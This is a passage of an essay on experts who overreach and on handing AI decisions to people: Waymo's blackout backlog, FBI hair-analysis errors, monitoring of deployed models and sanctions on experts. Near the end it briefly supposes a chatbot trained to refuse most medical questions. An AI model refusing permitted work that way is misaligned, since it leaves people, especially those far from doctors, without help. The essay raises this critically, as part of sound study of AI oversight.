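where *p*_m and *p*_h are the chances that the machine and the person are wrong, *C* is the cost of an error and *d* is the cost of waiting for the person. Dividing by *C* gives *p*_m − *p*_h > *d* ÷ *C*. If an error costs 1,000 units and the delay costs 20, the radiologist has to be more accurate than the machine by at least two percentage points.

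| Film | Machine's error rate | Radiologist's error rate | Cost if the machine reads it | Cost if the radiologist reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, fixed machine | 5% | 4% | 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| Child, portable machine | 40% | 5% | 400 | 50 + 20 = 70 |

The machine should keep the adult's film and hand over the child's. If the only radiologist were hours away and the delay cost 500, handing over the child's film would cost 550, compared with 400 if the machine kept it. Both options would be poor, so the hospital would need a third, such as letting the ward doctor treat the child based on symptoms.

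The hospital can measure *p*_m only inside the verified domain, where it least needs the rule. A child's film is outside that domain, so the hospital has to assume a pessimistic figure for *p*_m. It should not assume that *p*_h is low, since a radiologist who rarely sees children may also read their films badly.

Delay also does more harm when more cases are already waiting, and a fleet of automated taxis in San Francisco showed how quickly that harm can grow.

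### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before crossing and waits at the junction until they answer.

These staff give advice and do not drive the cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

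Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that the first traffic signals failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal and the answers slowed down. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo gave the regulator the same explanation in January but declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets.

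Three weeks later, Waymo released figures for noon to 11 pm. In that period, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. A count by the city's transport agency, SFCTA, of at least 63 retrievals matches this. SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

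At least three of the cars hindered emergency services. SFCTA reports that an ambulance lost 40 minutes and that cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The city also had trouble reaching a person at Waymo. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

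Waiting for confirmation was cautious for a single car but dangerous when many cars did it at once. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. An article for Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to clear if remote staff deal with each car separately.

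Waymo introduced the confirmation checks when it had far fewer cars. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. A Waymo director told city officials that cars in a marked area no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

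This fix reduces hand-overs by letting the cars do more unaided. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can, although remote staff may have confirmed some of those crossings. The fix also applies only to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported.

### More cases than reviewers

A deployer can have the same problem with any AI system that hands cases to people. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases an hour and hands over 2% of them, or 20. Ten reviewers who can each handle six an hour can review up to 60. If the inputs change and the system hands over 20%, the reviewers receive 200 cases an hour and 140 go unreviewed.

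After three hours, 420 cases are waiting, and a reviewer will not reach the newest for another seven hours. If the rate then drops back to 2%, the team can clear only 40 of the waiting cases an hour and needs ten and a half hours to catch up.

All this can happen even when the detector works perfectly. A distribution shift affects many cases at once, so the better a system is at recognising unfamiliar inputs, the more cases it hands over when reviewers are busiest. A deployer who staffs for the average week will have too few reviewers when this happens. But hiring for the worst week is expensive. Handling 200 cases an hour would take 34 reviewers, who would be busy only about a tenth of the time in normal conditions.

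A cheaper plan is to keep some reviewers on call and have the team start with the cases where human review reduces the expected loss most. The deployer also needs a rule for when to stop accepting cases. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began. If the deployer in this example stopped taking the unfamiliar cases once 60 were waiting (an hour's work for the team), it would stop after about 26 minutes. Without such a rule, managers under pressure may raise the threshold for handing cases over, which shortens the queue by letting the machine decide the cases it is worst at. Full review, as in Utah's prescription pilot, is also limited by reviewers' time if patient numbers grow faster than doctor numbers.

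### The wrong specialist

A reviewer who lacks the skills a case needs is little help, even with plenty of time. Mars (2026) argues in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* that experts are especially prone to confident mistakes on problems that look like their usual ones but have different causes. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data. It applies the idea to AI systems that contain a router, a component that chooses which specialist handles an input. The specialists may be separate models, software tools or parts of a single model.

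A router can choose the wrong specialist even when the right one is available. Mars gives the example of the question "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" If a fisherman asks it, the words "net" and "load" may send it to a computing specialist, which will give a fluent answer about network traffic.

A router can also receive a question that none of its specialists can answer. Many routers have to choose one anyway, because they turn their scores for the specialists into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a router uses the softmax formula and scores three specialists 10.2, 10.1 and 10, meaning that all of them suit the question well. The weights are about 37%, 33% and 30%. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, meaning that none of them suits it, produce the same weights.

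Mars proposes different remedies for the two problems. The system could catch a wrong choice by consulting several specialists and treating disagreement as a warning. It could catch a gap by including a "meta-expert", a component that only judges whether any specialist is suitable. If none is, the system could abstain or ask for more context. Mars concedes that the same wording can mislead several specialists at once, in which case their agreement doesn't show that the choice was right.

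The theory may overstate how badly experts do outside their field. Mars predicts they will do worse than novices on problems that are misleadingly similar to their own, but in Wineburg's experiment historians working outside their speciality still did better than students. The comparison with human specialists also fits a system that chooses between separate models, such as one for law and one for medicine, better than it fits the parts of a single model, which are often not specialised by subject.

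A deployer needs to know whether it lacks the right expert or is failing to send cases to the one it has. If a hospital has a children's radiologist but its software sends children's films to a radiologist who reads only adult films, it should fix the routing. If it has no children's radiologist, it needs an agreement with a hospital that does.

Doctors can correct a bad referral because the specialist can send the patient back. A cardiologist who finds that a patient's chest pain comes from the stomach writes to the family doctor, who refers the patient to someone else. An AI system's hand-overs should work the same way, with the sender responsible for the case until someone accepts it. After two refusals, the case should go to a named person with the authority to assign it. Otherwise it could keep passing between specialists with no one handling it.

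## Finding overreach after the fact: audits, complaints and monitoring

If an expert goes beyond their competence without admitting it or handing the case over, and a judge lets the jury hear the opinion, only a later review will find the mistake, and that may take decades. In 1982 an FBI analyst testified that Donald Gates's hairs were "microscopically indistinguishable" from hairs on a victim's body, and a jury convicted Gates. DNA tests cleared him in 2009. His case and two like it led the FBI to reread its hair examiners' old testimony.

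### The FBI's hair examiners

A hair examiner uses a microscope to compare a hair from a crime scene with about 50 hairs from a suspect. The comparison can rule the suspect out, but if the hairs look alike, the examiner can say only that the suspect might be the source, because nobody has measured how many other people have similar hair.

In 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department agreed with two outside groups on what counted as exceeding these limits. An examiner made an error by:

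- stating or implying that the hair came from one person and nobody else;
- giving a probability, or calling a coincidence rare, without data to support it;
- citing the number of hairs they had examined in their career as evidence that they were right this time.

The groups were the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. According to the parties' joint statement, NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), the FBI had found nearly 3,000 cases that might qualify and had reviewed about 500. In 268 of these, an examiner had given evidence against a defendant at trial, and in 257 (96%) the testimony contained errors. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made errors in testimony or written reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers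 found errors in 33 of those cases. By then, nine of these defendants had been executed and five had died of other causes.

The FBI never published the review as a scientific study. Cole, Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, pieced together its methods and later results from scattered documents:

| Material reviewed | Number | With errors |
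|---|---|---|
| Trial testimony, 2015 | 268 | 257 (96%) |
| Trial testimony, 2018 update | 484 | 450 (93%) |
| Written reports, 2018 update | 1,729 | 856 (50%) |

An "error" here is an overstatement, whether or not the hair came from the defendant, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how many matches were wrong.

Examiners overstated their findings far more often in court than in written reports. Cole and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. The difference may also arise because testimony is longer than a report and so offers more chances to overstate, or because cases that go to trial differ from those that end in a guilty plea.

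The FBI had several earlier warnings. At a conference it hosted in 1985, its senior representatives accepted that hair comparison could not identify an individual. In 1991 someone complained that an examiner had used the phrase "perfect match", and managers advised against using it. In 1995 the judge in O.J. Simpson's murder trial barred an examiner from saying "match", and the head of the hair unit told staff to stop using the word. The last two warnings dealt with vocabulary, so examiners could still make the same claim in different words. The review that counted these claims began in 2012, 27 years after the conference.

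### A sound test on the wrong sample

Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, started with people whom DNA tests had cleared, whereas the FBI started with its own examiners. They looked for the trial transcripts of 156 such people whose trials had included forensic testimony, and obtained 137. In 82 of these trials (60%), a prosecution analyst drew a conclusion that misstated the data or had no data behind it. The 72 analysts responsible worked for 52 laboratories, practices or hospitals in 25 states, so a few bad analysts could not account for the problem.

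Gary Dotson's case shows how an analyst can overreach with a sound method. At his 1979 rape trial, an analyst testified that the semen came from a man with type B blood, like Dotson and 11% of white people. The blood typing worked and the 11% was accurate. But the victim also had type B blood, and her fluids in the sample could have hidden the man's type, so any man could have been the source. The analyst had taken a statistic that holds for samples from one person and applied it to a sample from two. A hospital might make a similar mistake by quoting an X-ray reader's accuracy on adults when the film is of a child.

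Invalid testimony appeared in 57 of the 100 trials with blood typing and 25 of the 65 with hair comparison. It also appeared in three of the 11 with DNA evidence, so a better method did not eliminate the problem.

Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project, and both researchers had represented some of the people in the study. They put the transcripts online so that others could check their judgments. They also warn that the sample is not typical, because every defendant was innocent, nearly all the cases were sexual assaults, and most of the convictions dated from the 1980s. The 60% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often analysts overreach in ordinary trials.

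### What cross-examination missed

Defence lawyers rarely questioned the invalid claims, and defence experts testified in only 19 of the trials that Garrett and Neufeld read. Courts often refused to pay for them. Without an expert, a lawyer may not know that a rape victim's blood type can mask her attacker's.

Even a good question from the defence could fail to correct an expert's overstatement for long. At Michael Blair's murder trial in Texas in 1994, the defence got the hair examiner to admit that he could not say for certain whose hair it was. The prosecutor then had him agree that two hairs came either from Blair or from someone with "those exact same characteristics". The jury did not hear how many such people there might be, because nobody knew.

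Questioning could also make weak evidence sound stronger. At Drew Whitley's 1989 trial in Pennsylvania, the examiner, Dorothy Menges, first said that the hair fragments were too small for her to call them consistent with Whitley's. The defence lawyer and the judge pressed her to clarify, and after several attempts she told the judge that they were consistent. She took this back when the defence lawyer pointed out the contradiction. In his closing speech, the prosecutor claimed she had "no doubt" that the hairs were Whitley's, although she had told the judge she could not say so. The defence asked for a mistrial. The judge could not remember exactly what Menges had said, and told the jurors to rely on their own memories.

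Appeals seldom helped. According to the University of Virginia, where he taught law, Garrett blames both courts' reliance on old precedents that admit unsound testimony and the doctrine of finality, which makes it hard for prisoners to challenge old evidence.

These trials were also limited in a way that better lawyers could not have fixed, because a lawyer sees one expert in one case, where "I have examined thousands of hairs" sounds like a fair account of experience. Someone has to read many transcripts side by side to discover that a whole unit relies on the same unsupported claim.

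### Charles Smith and the Ontario coroners

In Ontario, a trial exposed an expert's mistakes, but the people who employed him did not act. Charles Smith, a pathologist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was the province's leading expert on suspicious deaths of children through the 1990s. He had trained in children's diseases but had no formal training in forensic pathology, which deals with deaths that may be crimes. The two fields are close enough that police, prosecutors and judges took him for an expert in both.

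In 1991 a judge acquitted a babysitter who was 12 when a toddler in her care died. Several defence experts had contradicted Smith, and the judge criticised his work at length. The coroner's office kept using him for another decade. Relatives in some cases complained to the doctors' regulator, which at first believed it had no authority over work done for the coroner.

Ontario's chief coroner ordered a full review in 2005. Five outside experts examined 45 suspicious deaths since 1991 in which Smith had done the autopsy or given an opinion. They disputed his conclusions in 20 cases, and courts had found someone guilty in at least 12 of those. One of the people convicted, William Mullins-Johnson, had spent about 12 years in prison for murdering his niece, although the medical evidence did not show that anyone had killed her. An appeal court acquitted him in 2007.

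The province then set up a public inquiry under Stephen Goudge, an appeal judge. In his 2008 report, Goudge blamed Smith's lack of training and Smith's belief that his job was to support the prosecution. He also blamed the senior coroners who were supposed to supervise Smith. They had little forensic training themselves, so they were poorly placed to notice his mistakes. The outside experts found the mistakes by reviewing slides, photographs and reports that had been available for years.

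### How much routine review misses

Smith's work might have come under review much earlier if someone had examined a sample of it every year. Hospitals do something like this. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires them to review each doctor's performance regularly, using measures such as complication rates. These reviews can reveal a large change in results, but most doctors treat too few patients of any one kind for the reviews to reveal a small one.

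Suppose a surgeon does 50 operations a year, a normal complication rate is 2%, and the hospital investigates anyone with three or more complications. It will investigate about 8% of normal surgeons each year. A surgeon whose true rate is 4%, twice the normal rate, has only a 32% chance of being investigated in a given year.

In peer review, colleagues read the records of individual cases. They can spot poor reasoning that complication rates miss because the patient recovered. But they often disagree. Goldman reviewed the research in 1992 and found that doctors' agreement about the quality of care was only slightly better than chance. Colleagues may also overlook errors they share. The FBI had taught several hundred state and local examiners in two-week courses, using some of the same flawed language. In the 15 state and local cases where Cole and colleagues knew that the FBI had trained the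 examiner, 80% of the testimony contained errors, about twice the rate in the other state and local cases.

Reports and complaints depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. A 2011 study of three American hospitals by Classen and colleagues found 393 cases of harm in 795 patients' records, of which the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. The Harvard Medical Practice Study identified 280 patients injured by negligent care in New York hospitals in 1984, and only eight of them filed a malpractice claim. Most of this harm had nothing to do with doctors leaving their field, but there is no obvious reason why patients would be better at noticing when doctors do.

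Some complaints reveal little about an expert's competence. The Expert Witness Institute warns that people representing themselves in court sometimes complain about an expert to unsettle them. It also notes that a court may rely on an expert's evidence while a regulator still has questions about how the expert did the work. A complaint is a reason to look at a case, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many mistakes experts make.

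### Approved wording

An institution can also decide in advance what its experts may say. Since 2018 the US Justice Department has published approved wording for its forensic examiners, discipline by discipline. Examiners may not claim that their method never fails, or cite the number of examinations they have done as a measure of their accuracy. These rules target the errors that reviewers found in the hair cases, and they make later audits easier because a reviewer can compare a transcript with a fixed list. They bind only the department's own examiners, but state and local laboratories do most American forensic work.

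Careful wording may protect defendants less than we would hope. Cole and colleagues examined 118 cases in which examiners had linked a hair to someone the courts later exonerated. State and local examiners had stayed within the FBI's limits in 61% of their cases. The most common phrases were modest, such as "similar" and "consistent with". At Steven Avery's rape trial in 1985, an examiner said only that it was "not impossible" that a hair on his shirt came from the victim. The jury convicted him, and DNA later showed that another man had committed the crime.

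These cases cannot show how much the hair evidence mattered, because juries usually heard other evidence too and the study had no acquittals for comparison. But Cole and colleagues also cite an experiment in which "match" and the more cautious "similar in all microscopic characteristics" hurt the defence equally. A phrase like "consistent with" leaves jurors to guess how strong the evidence is. Approved wording should therefore include a measured error rate, and if nobody has measured one, it is better to exclude the opinion.

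A hospital can enforce such a rule on its X-ray software more strictly than a laboratory can on a witness. The software could print "pneumonia likely; wrong on 5 in 100 films of this type", or no diagnosis if no one has tested it on that type. Unlike a witness, it can't be pressed by a lawyer into saying more. A chatbot is harder to control, because it writes its own sentences and a persistent user may get a firmer answer by asking again.

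### How quickly users' questions change

A deployer who tests a chatbot carefully before launch may find that its users soon ask different things. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM*, using WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to OpenAI's models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. They divided the English requests by date, type of user (such as early or late adopters) and place. The average similarity score was 0.54 between requests from different periods and 0.05 between requests from different places, with lower scores meaning less similar collections of text.

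They then trained small language models on one group's requests and tested them on another's. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on the kind of requests used in the test, and GPT-4o judged which copy gave the better answer. Across 192 combinations, the copy trained on a different group's requests lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the two groups were different types of user.

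A loss can reflect an answer that was only slightly less helpful, so the 73% figure doesn't measure how much worse the models became or how often either copy was wrong. In one example, a model trained on months 0 to 3 was tested on questions from month 7. It lost 53% of comparisons to a copy whose training data ran up to month 7, tied 15% and won about 30%. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less affected. Still, a deployer that tests a chatbot on its first customers has good reason to test again when a new group arrives, even if the chatbot has not changed.

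### Signals that need no correct answers

Until it learns the correct diagnoses, which for some patients it never does, a hospital can track things that it knows at once:

- the mix of inputs, such as patients' ages and the share of films from portable machines;
- the reader's average confidence, and how often detectors flag a film as unfamiliar;
- how often the reader declines a film or hands it over;
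- how often doctors overrule it;
- how often a second program disagrees with it.

These signals are all easy to collect, but any of them can mislead. The share of portable films can rise without causing more mistakes if the reader handles them well. Mistakes can also increase while all the signals stay flat, for example if the reader and the second program fail on the same films and busy doctors stop checking. To learn the error rate, the hospital needs someone to supply correct answers for at least a sample of films.

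### A few expert labels and many cheap ones

Expert labels are expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few of them with many automatic ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = automatic rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate on labelled cases − automatic rate on labelled cases).

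Suppose the X-ray reader handles 1,000 films and a radiologist checks 100 of them at random, finding 9 mistakes. A second program compares its own diagnoses with the reader's on the same 100 films and reports 13 mistakes, 8 of them real. It reports mistakes in 12% of the other 900 films. The estimate of the reader's mistake rate is 12% + (9% − 13%) = 8%. The part in brackets corrects for the second program reporting too many mistakes, so the estimate is right on average even if that program is poor.

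A poor program does make the estimate less precise than a good one would, though. With the radiologist's labels alone, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 2.9 percentage points. Adding the second program reduces it only to about 2.6. If the program had flagged 10 of the 100 films as mistakes, including all 9 real ones, and about 10% of the rest, the standard error would fall to about 1.4 points, the same as if the radiologist had labeled about 400 films.

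Zhang and colleagues add a factor that controls how much weight the automatic labels get. The software calculates this factor from recent cases, so a program's labels count for less if they keep differing from the experts'.

### An alarm with a limit on false alarms

A hospital that recalculates its estimate every day also needs a statistical test that stays valid however often staff look at the result. If it applies an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate once a day, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰), assuming the days are independent.

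Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, build a monitor from an imaginary betting game. Before each new input arrives, the software bets that some feature will be more common than it used to be. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and no strategy makes a profit on average. A large profit is therefore evidence of a change.

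Take the share of portable films. The hospital collects calibration films from before the period it wants to monitor, and 10% of them are portable. The software starts with a score of 0 and updates it after each new film:

new score = (1 + old score) × (1 + *λ* × *r*).

Here *r* is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for a portable film and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 for any other. The size of the bet, *λ*, is 0.5, so a portable film multiplies the money in play by 1.45 and any other film by 0.95. The game adds 1 unit of new money before each film because the change might start with that film.

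If 10% of films are still portable, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1, so the score grows on average only by the 1 unit added for each film. If the alarm goes off at a score of 10,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 films, or 100 days at 100 films a day.

Now suppose the emergency ward starts sending films and the portable share jumps to 40%:

| Film | Portable? | Multiplier | Score |
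|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2 | No | 0.95 | 2.33 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.45 | 4.82 |
| 4 | No | 0.95 | 5.53 |
| 5 | No | 0.95 | 6.21 |

If this pattern repeats, the score passes 1,000 at film 41 and 10,000 at film 58. Waiting for the higher score makes false alarms about ten times rarer and delays the alarm by only 17 films. In practice, portable films would arrive in a random order, so the alarm could come earlier or later.

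The calibration films must be representative, because if the true portable share had been 15% all along, the average multiplier would be 1.025 instead of 1, and the score would tend to climb even though nothing had changed. Zhou and colleagues prove that the false-alarm limit holds as the calibration set becomes very large. In their experiments, 30 calibration cases were enough, but a hospital with an archive of films can easily use several hundred.

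A bet on portable films would also miss a change in patients' ages. The method lets the software change its bets, as long as it chooses each one before seeing the next input. Zhou and colleagues tried programs that learn from earlier inputs what seems to have changed, and others that use a language model to suggest possible changes in words. They tested these on three real collections of text or images, including one from an AI scribe in use at a clinic. The adaptive programs detected changes sooner than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate. When a change was simple to describe, the programs using a language model detected it fastest, and the suggestions also gave staff a description of what to look for.

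### How long an alarm takes

Zhou's alarm shows that the data have changed, but not that the system is making more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' alarm goes off only when the error rate has probably risen by more than a chosen amount. They tested it on a small language model answering a mixture of medical exam, biomedical research, general knowledge and common-sense questions. At step 200 they began adding questions that a larger model had got wrong, so the change was in difficulty rather than subject.

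At each step, the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 with automatic labels. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the model answered about 3,500 more questions before the alarm came at about step 500. Using true labels alone, the alarm came at step 530. With GPT-4.1, a better automatic judge, it came at about step 450.

In a similar test on images that gradually became noisier, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

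These gains are modest, and in most of the experiments the researchers set a fairly lenient limit on false alarms, allowing up to a 25% chance that the monitor would ever raise one. In a separate check on the language model, they set the limit at 15%, and false alarms stayed below it.

Some of the delay arises because the monitor measures the average error rate since it started, so a long good record can hide a bad month. Suppose a system makes 5% errors for ten months and then 20%, with the same number of cases each month, and the alarm limit is 10%. The true average does not pass 10% until five months after the change, so even a perfect monitor of that average would take that long to raise an alarm. A hospital could restart the average every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so it would need a stricter threshold.

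### Replaying the record

A hospital that keeps every film and output can audit its software far more thoroughly than anyone could audit the hair examiners. Cole and colleagues had no complete transcript for about 70% of their cases. Even with a transcript, reviewers could not find out what an examiner would have said if the prosecutor had asked a different question. The hospital can rerun an old film through the same version of the software with one detail changed, for example by covering the mark that a portable machine leaves. If the diagnosis changes, the software was reacting to the mark.

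Replaying can also find the people a mistake affected. The FBI had to track down decades-old transcripts and reports one by one, and in 2015 it was still looking for many of them. It also left the states to check the examiners it had trained. By 2023, as far as Cole and colleagues could tell, no more than 17 states had started such audits, and none had published results. When a hospital corrects its AI X-ray reader, it can run the new version on its whole archive overnight and list every patient whose diagnosis changes.

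The list will not show which diagnosis is right, so a radiologist has to look at those films, and films of children need a radiologist who knows children's chests. Ontario's coroners had the evidence of Smith's mistakes in their files for years, but nobody qualified had looked at it. The hospital also has to choose the films for its regular checks carefully. If 2% of films show children, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, too few to show whether the software reads children's films badly. The hospital would do better to check 50 films of children and 50 of adults, calculate an error rate for each group, and weight those rates by each group's true share of films to estimate the overall rate.

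## Sanctions: who is punished, and whether it changes behaviour

When a review finds that an expert went beyond their competence, a regulator, court or client can impose a penalty. The penalty may stop that expert from doing it again, and fear of it may make other experts more careful. A penalty can change an AI system's behaviour only through the people and companies responsible for the system, so the effect depends on which of them is penalised and what they can change.

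### Roy Meadow and two cot deaths

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, one in 1996 and the other in 1998. Prosecutors charged her with murdering both. At her trial in 1999, they called Roy Meadow, a leading paediatrician and an authority on child abuse. He told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden infant deaths with no known cause) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner in the Grand National horse race four years running. The jury convicted her by ten votes to two.

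Meadow's figure came from a large study of infant deaths, which put the risk of a cot death at 1 in 8,543 for families in which nobody smoked, someone earned a wage and the mother was over 26. Squaring 8,543 gives about 73 million. The study included the same calculation, with a caution that it ignored other factors that might run in families.

The chance of two deaths is

P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given the first).

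Squaring the risk of one death gives the chance of two only if the deaths are independent, meaning that the first does not make the second more likely. But brothers share genes and a home, so an unknown cause that killed one may also kill the other. If a first cot death makes a second ten times as likely, the chance of both is about 1 in 7.3 million.

Even a correct figure would not have given the chance that Clark was innocent. Mothers very rarely murder two babies, so the jury also needed to know whether double murder or double cot death was more common. The mathematician Ray Hill (2004), in *Multiple Sudden Infant Deaths*, estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double infant murders by about nine to one. If those were the only possible explanations, and leaving the other evidence aside, about 90% of mothers in Clark's position would be innocent. Meadow knew a great deal about how children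 die, but this question also required statistics.

Clark's first appeal failed in 2000, when the judges treated the statistic as a side issue. The next year, the Royal Statistical Society publicly objected that the figure had no statistical basis. In 2003 the Court of Appeal quashed her convictions, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed tests that found bacteria in her second son's body. The judges added that the statistic would probably have been reason enough to quash the convictions if her lawyers had argued the point fully. Clark had spent more than three years in prison, and she died in 2007 at 42.

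The General Medical Council struck Meadow off the medical register in 2005. A High Court judge reversed this in early 2006 and ruled that a regulator could not discipline witnesses over their evidence unless the trial judge had referred them. In *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006), the Court of Appeal unanimously rejected that immunity, confirming that regulators could punish experts for what they say in court. But by two to one it agreed with the judge that Meadow's honest mistake did not amount to serious professional misconduct, so he went unpunished.

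### From a three-month ban to erasure

British courts have since tried to fit the penalty to the part of an expert's work that went wrong. Dr Pool was a psychiatrist on the specialist register for learning disability but not for general adult psychiatry. In 2011 he gave expert evidence on whether a paramedic with a personality disorder was fit to work, and suggested she might remain unfit for two years or longer. The hearing excluded his evidence, and the paramedic reported him to the General Medical Council, which suspended him for three months.

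In 2014 the High Court agreed that Pool had acted outside his competence but replaced the suspension with a three-month ban on accepting work as an expert witness, according to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (*Case Update*, 2014). The suspension would have stopped him from treating patients, although nobody had criticised his treatment of them.

Waney Squier's case was harder because she also held an unpopular opinion. She specialised in children's brains and was one of a minority of experts who doubted that a particular combination of three signs proved that someone had shaken a baby. A tribunal found that she had dishonestly misled courts in five cases, and erased her from the register in 2016. Kingsley Napley's *The importance of staying within your field of expertise* (2017) explains that she was charged with straying outside her field and misrepresenting other people's research,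 not with holding her view of shaken babies.

On appeal, the judge overturned most of the findings of dishonesty. He still found that she had sometimes given evidence outside her expertise and cited papers for things they did not say. He let her go on practising as a doctor but barred her from giving expert evidence in British courts for three years. It was important to judge her conduct as a witness separately from her opinion, because punishing the opinion itself would have discouraged defence experts from questioning a diagnosis that sends parents to prison.

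A limited penalty doesn't always change behaviour. In 2022 a tribunal found that the psychiatrist Seshni Moodliar had copied parts of another person's report and had testified without knowing enough about diminished responsibility, a partial defence to murder. It put conditions on her registration for 18 months so that she could learn from her mistakes. The Expert Witness Institute reported that a later tribunal found very similar misconduct in another case, including more copying and a lack of the necessary expertise. Moodliar had taken relevant courses but had not applied what they taught, and the tribunal ordered her removal from the medical register.

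Clients can also sue for damages. After a drunk driver hit Paul Jones's motorcycle, his psychologist, Sue Kaney, diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. She then signed a joint statement with the opposing expert that contradicted her diagnosis and called Jones deceitful. She later said the statement did not reflect what she had agreed and that she had felt under pressure. Jones settled for far less than he had hoped. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled five to two that experts are no longer immune from negligence claims by their own clients.

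The ruling did not let people sue the opposing side's expert. Clark could not have sued Meadow under it, because he had testified for the prosecution. An expert who overstates a case usually harms the opposing party, while the client who is allowed to sue may benefit.

In the United States, professional associations can discipline their members too. Donald Austin, a neurosurgeon, testified for a patient who had suffered permanent damage to a throat nerve during neck surgery. He claimed most neurosurgeons would agree that the surgeon must have been careless, though Austin himself had done only 25 to 30 such operations in more than 30 years. The surgeon complained to the American Association of Neurological Surgeons, which suspended Austin for six months.

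Austin sued the association, saying that his yearly income from expert work had fallen from about $220,000 to $77,000. He also objected that the association had punished only members who testified for patients. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2001 (*Austin v. American Association of Neurological Surgeons*), holding that this sort of self-regulation helps the courts. His objection deserves more weight than the court gave it, because surgeons have a shared interest in discouraging testimony against surgeons.

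### What fear of a penalty does

Regulators seldom impose serious penalties on doctors. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, found in 2021 that even the most active state medical board, Kentucky's, had taken only about 2.3 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors. That figure covers all kinds of misconduct, so penalties for overreach in court must be much rarer.

Experts can fear a penalty even when it is unlikely. A 2004 survey by the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health found that 14% of the paediatricians who responded had faced a complaint over child-protection work. Complaints rose from fewer than 20 in 1995 to more than 100 in 2003, so the pressure on paediatricians began well before the General Medical Council punished Meadow.

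Family courts in England later had trouble finding medical experts. A working group set up by the courts' senior judge surveyed more than 700 professionals and blamed low fees, awkward court procedures, a lack of training and support, and criticism from judges and the press. Fear of punishment seems to have been one deterrent among several. In *Jones v Kaney*, the majority observed that barristers had lost a similar immunity a decade earlier without becoming less willing to do their duty.

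Better evidence on whether liability changes behaviour comes from ordinary medicine. Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference to estimate that immunity from lawsuits cut hospital spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. So the threat of a lawsuit did change doctors' behaviour, mainly by making them provide more care. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between greater liability and better care.

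A developer could react in the same defensive way. If a company is penalised for every harmful medical answer but never for withholding a useful one, its cheapest response is to train a chatbot to refuse most medical questions. People with no doctor nearby would then bear much of the harm.

### Who can respond to a penalty

A penalty deters an expert who foresees it, cares about it and can adjust in time. The first of these often fails with overreach, because experts may not notice that they have left their field. Meadow probably did not think of himself as practising statistics. The chain looks different for each party behind an AI system:

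| | Foresees the penalty | Has something to lose | Can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Only if its training or instructions mention one | No licence, income or reputation of its own | Not permanently, unless someone changes it |
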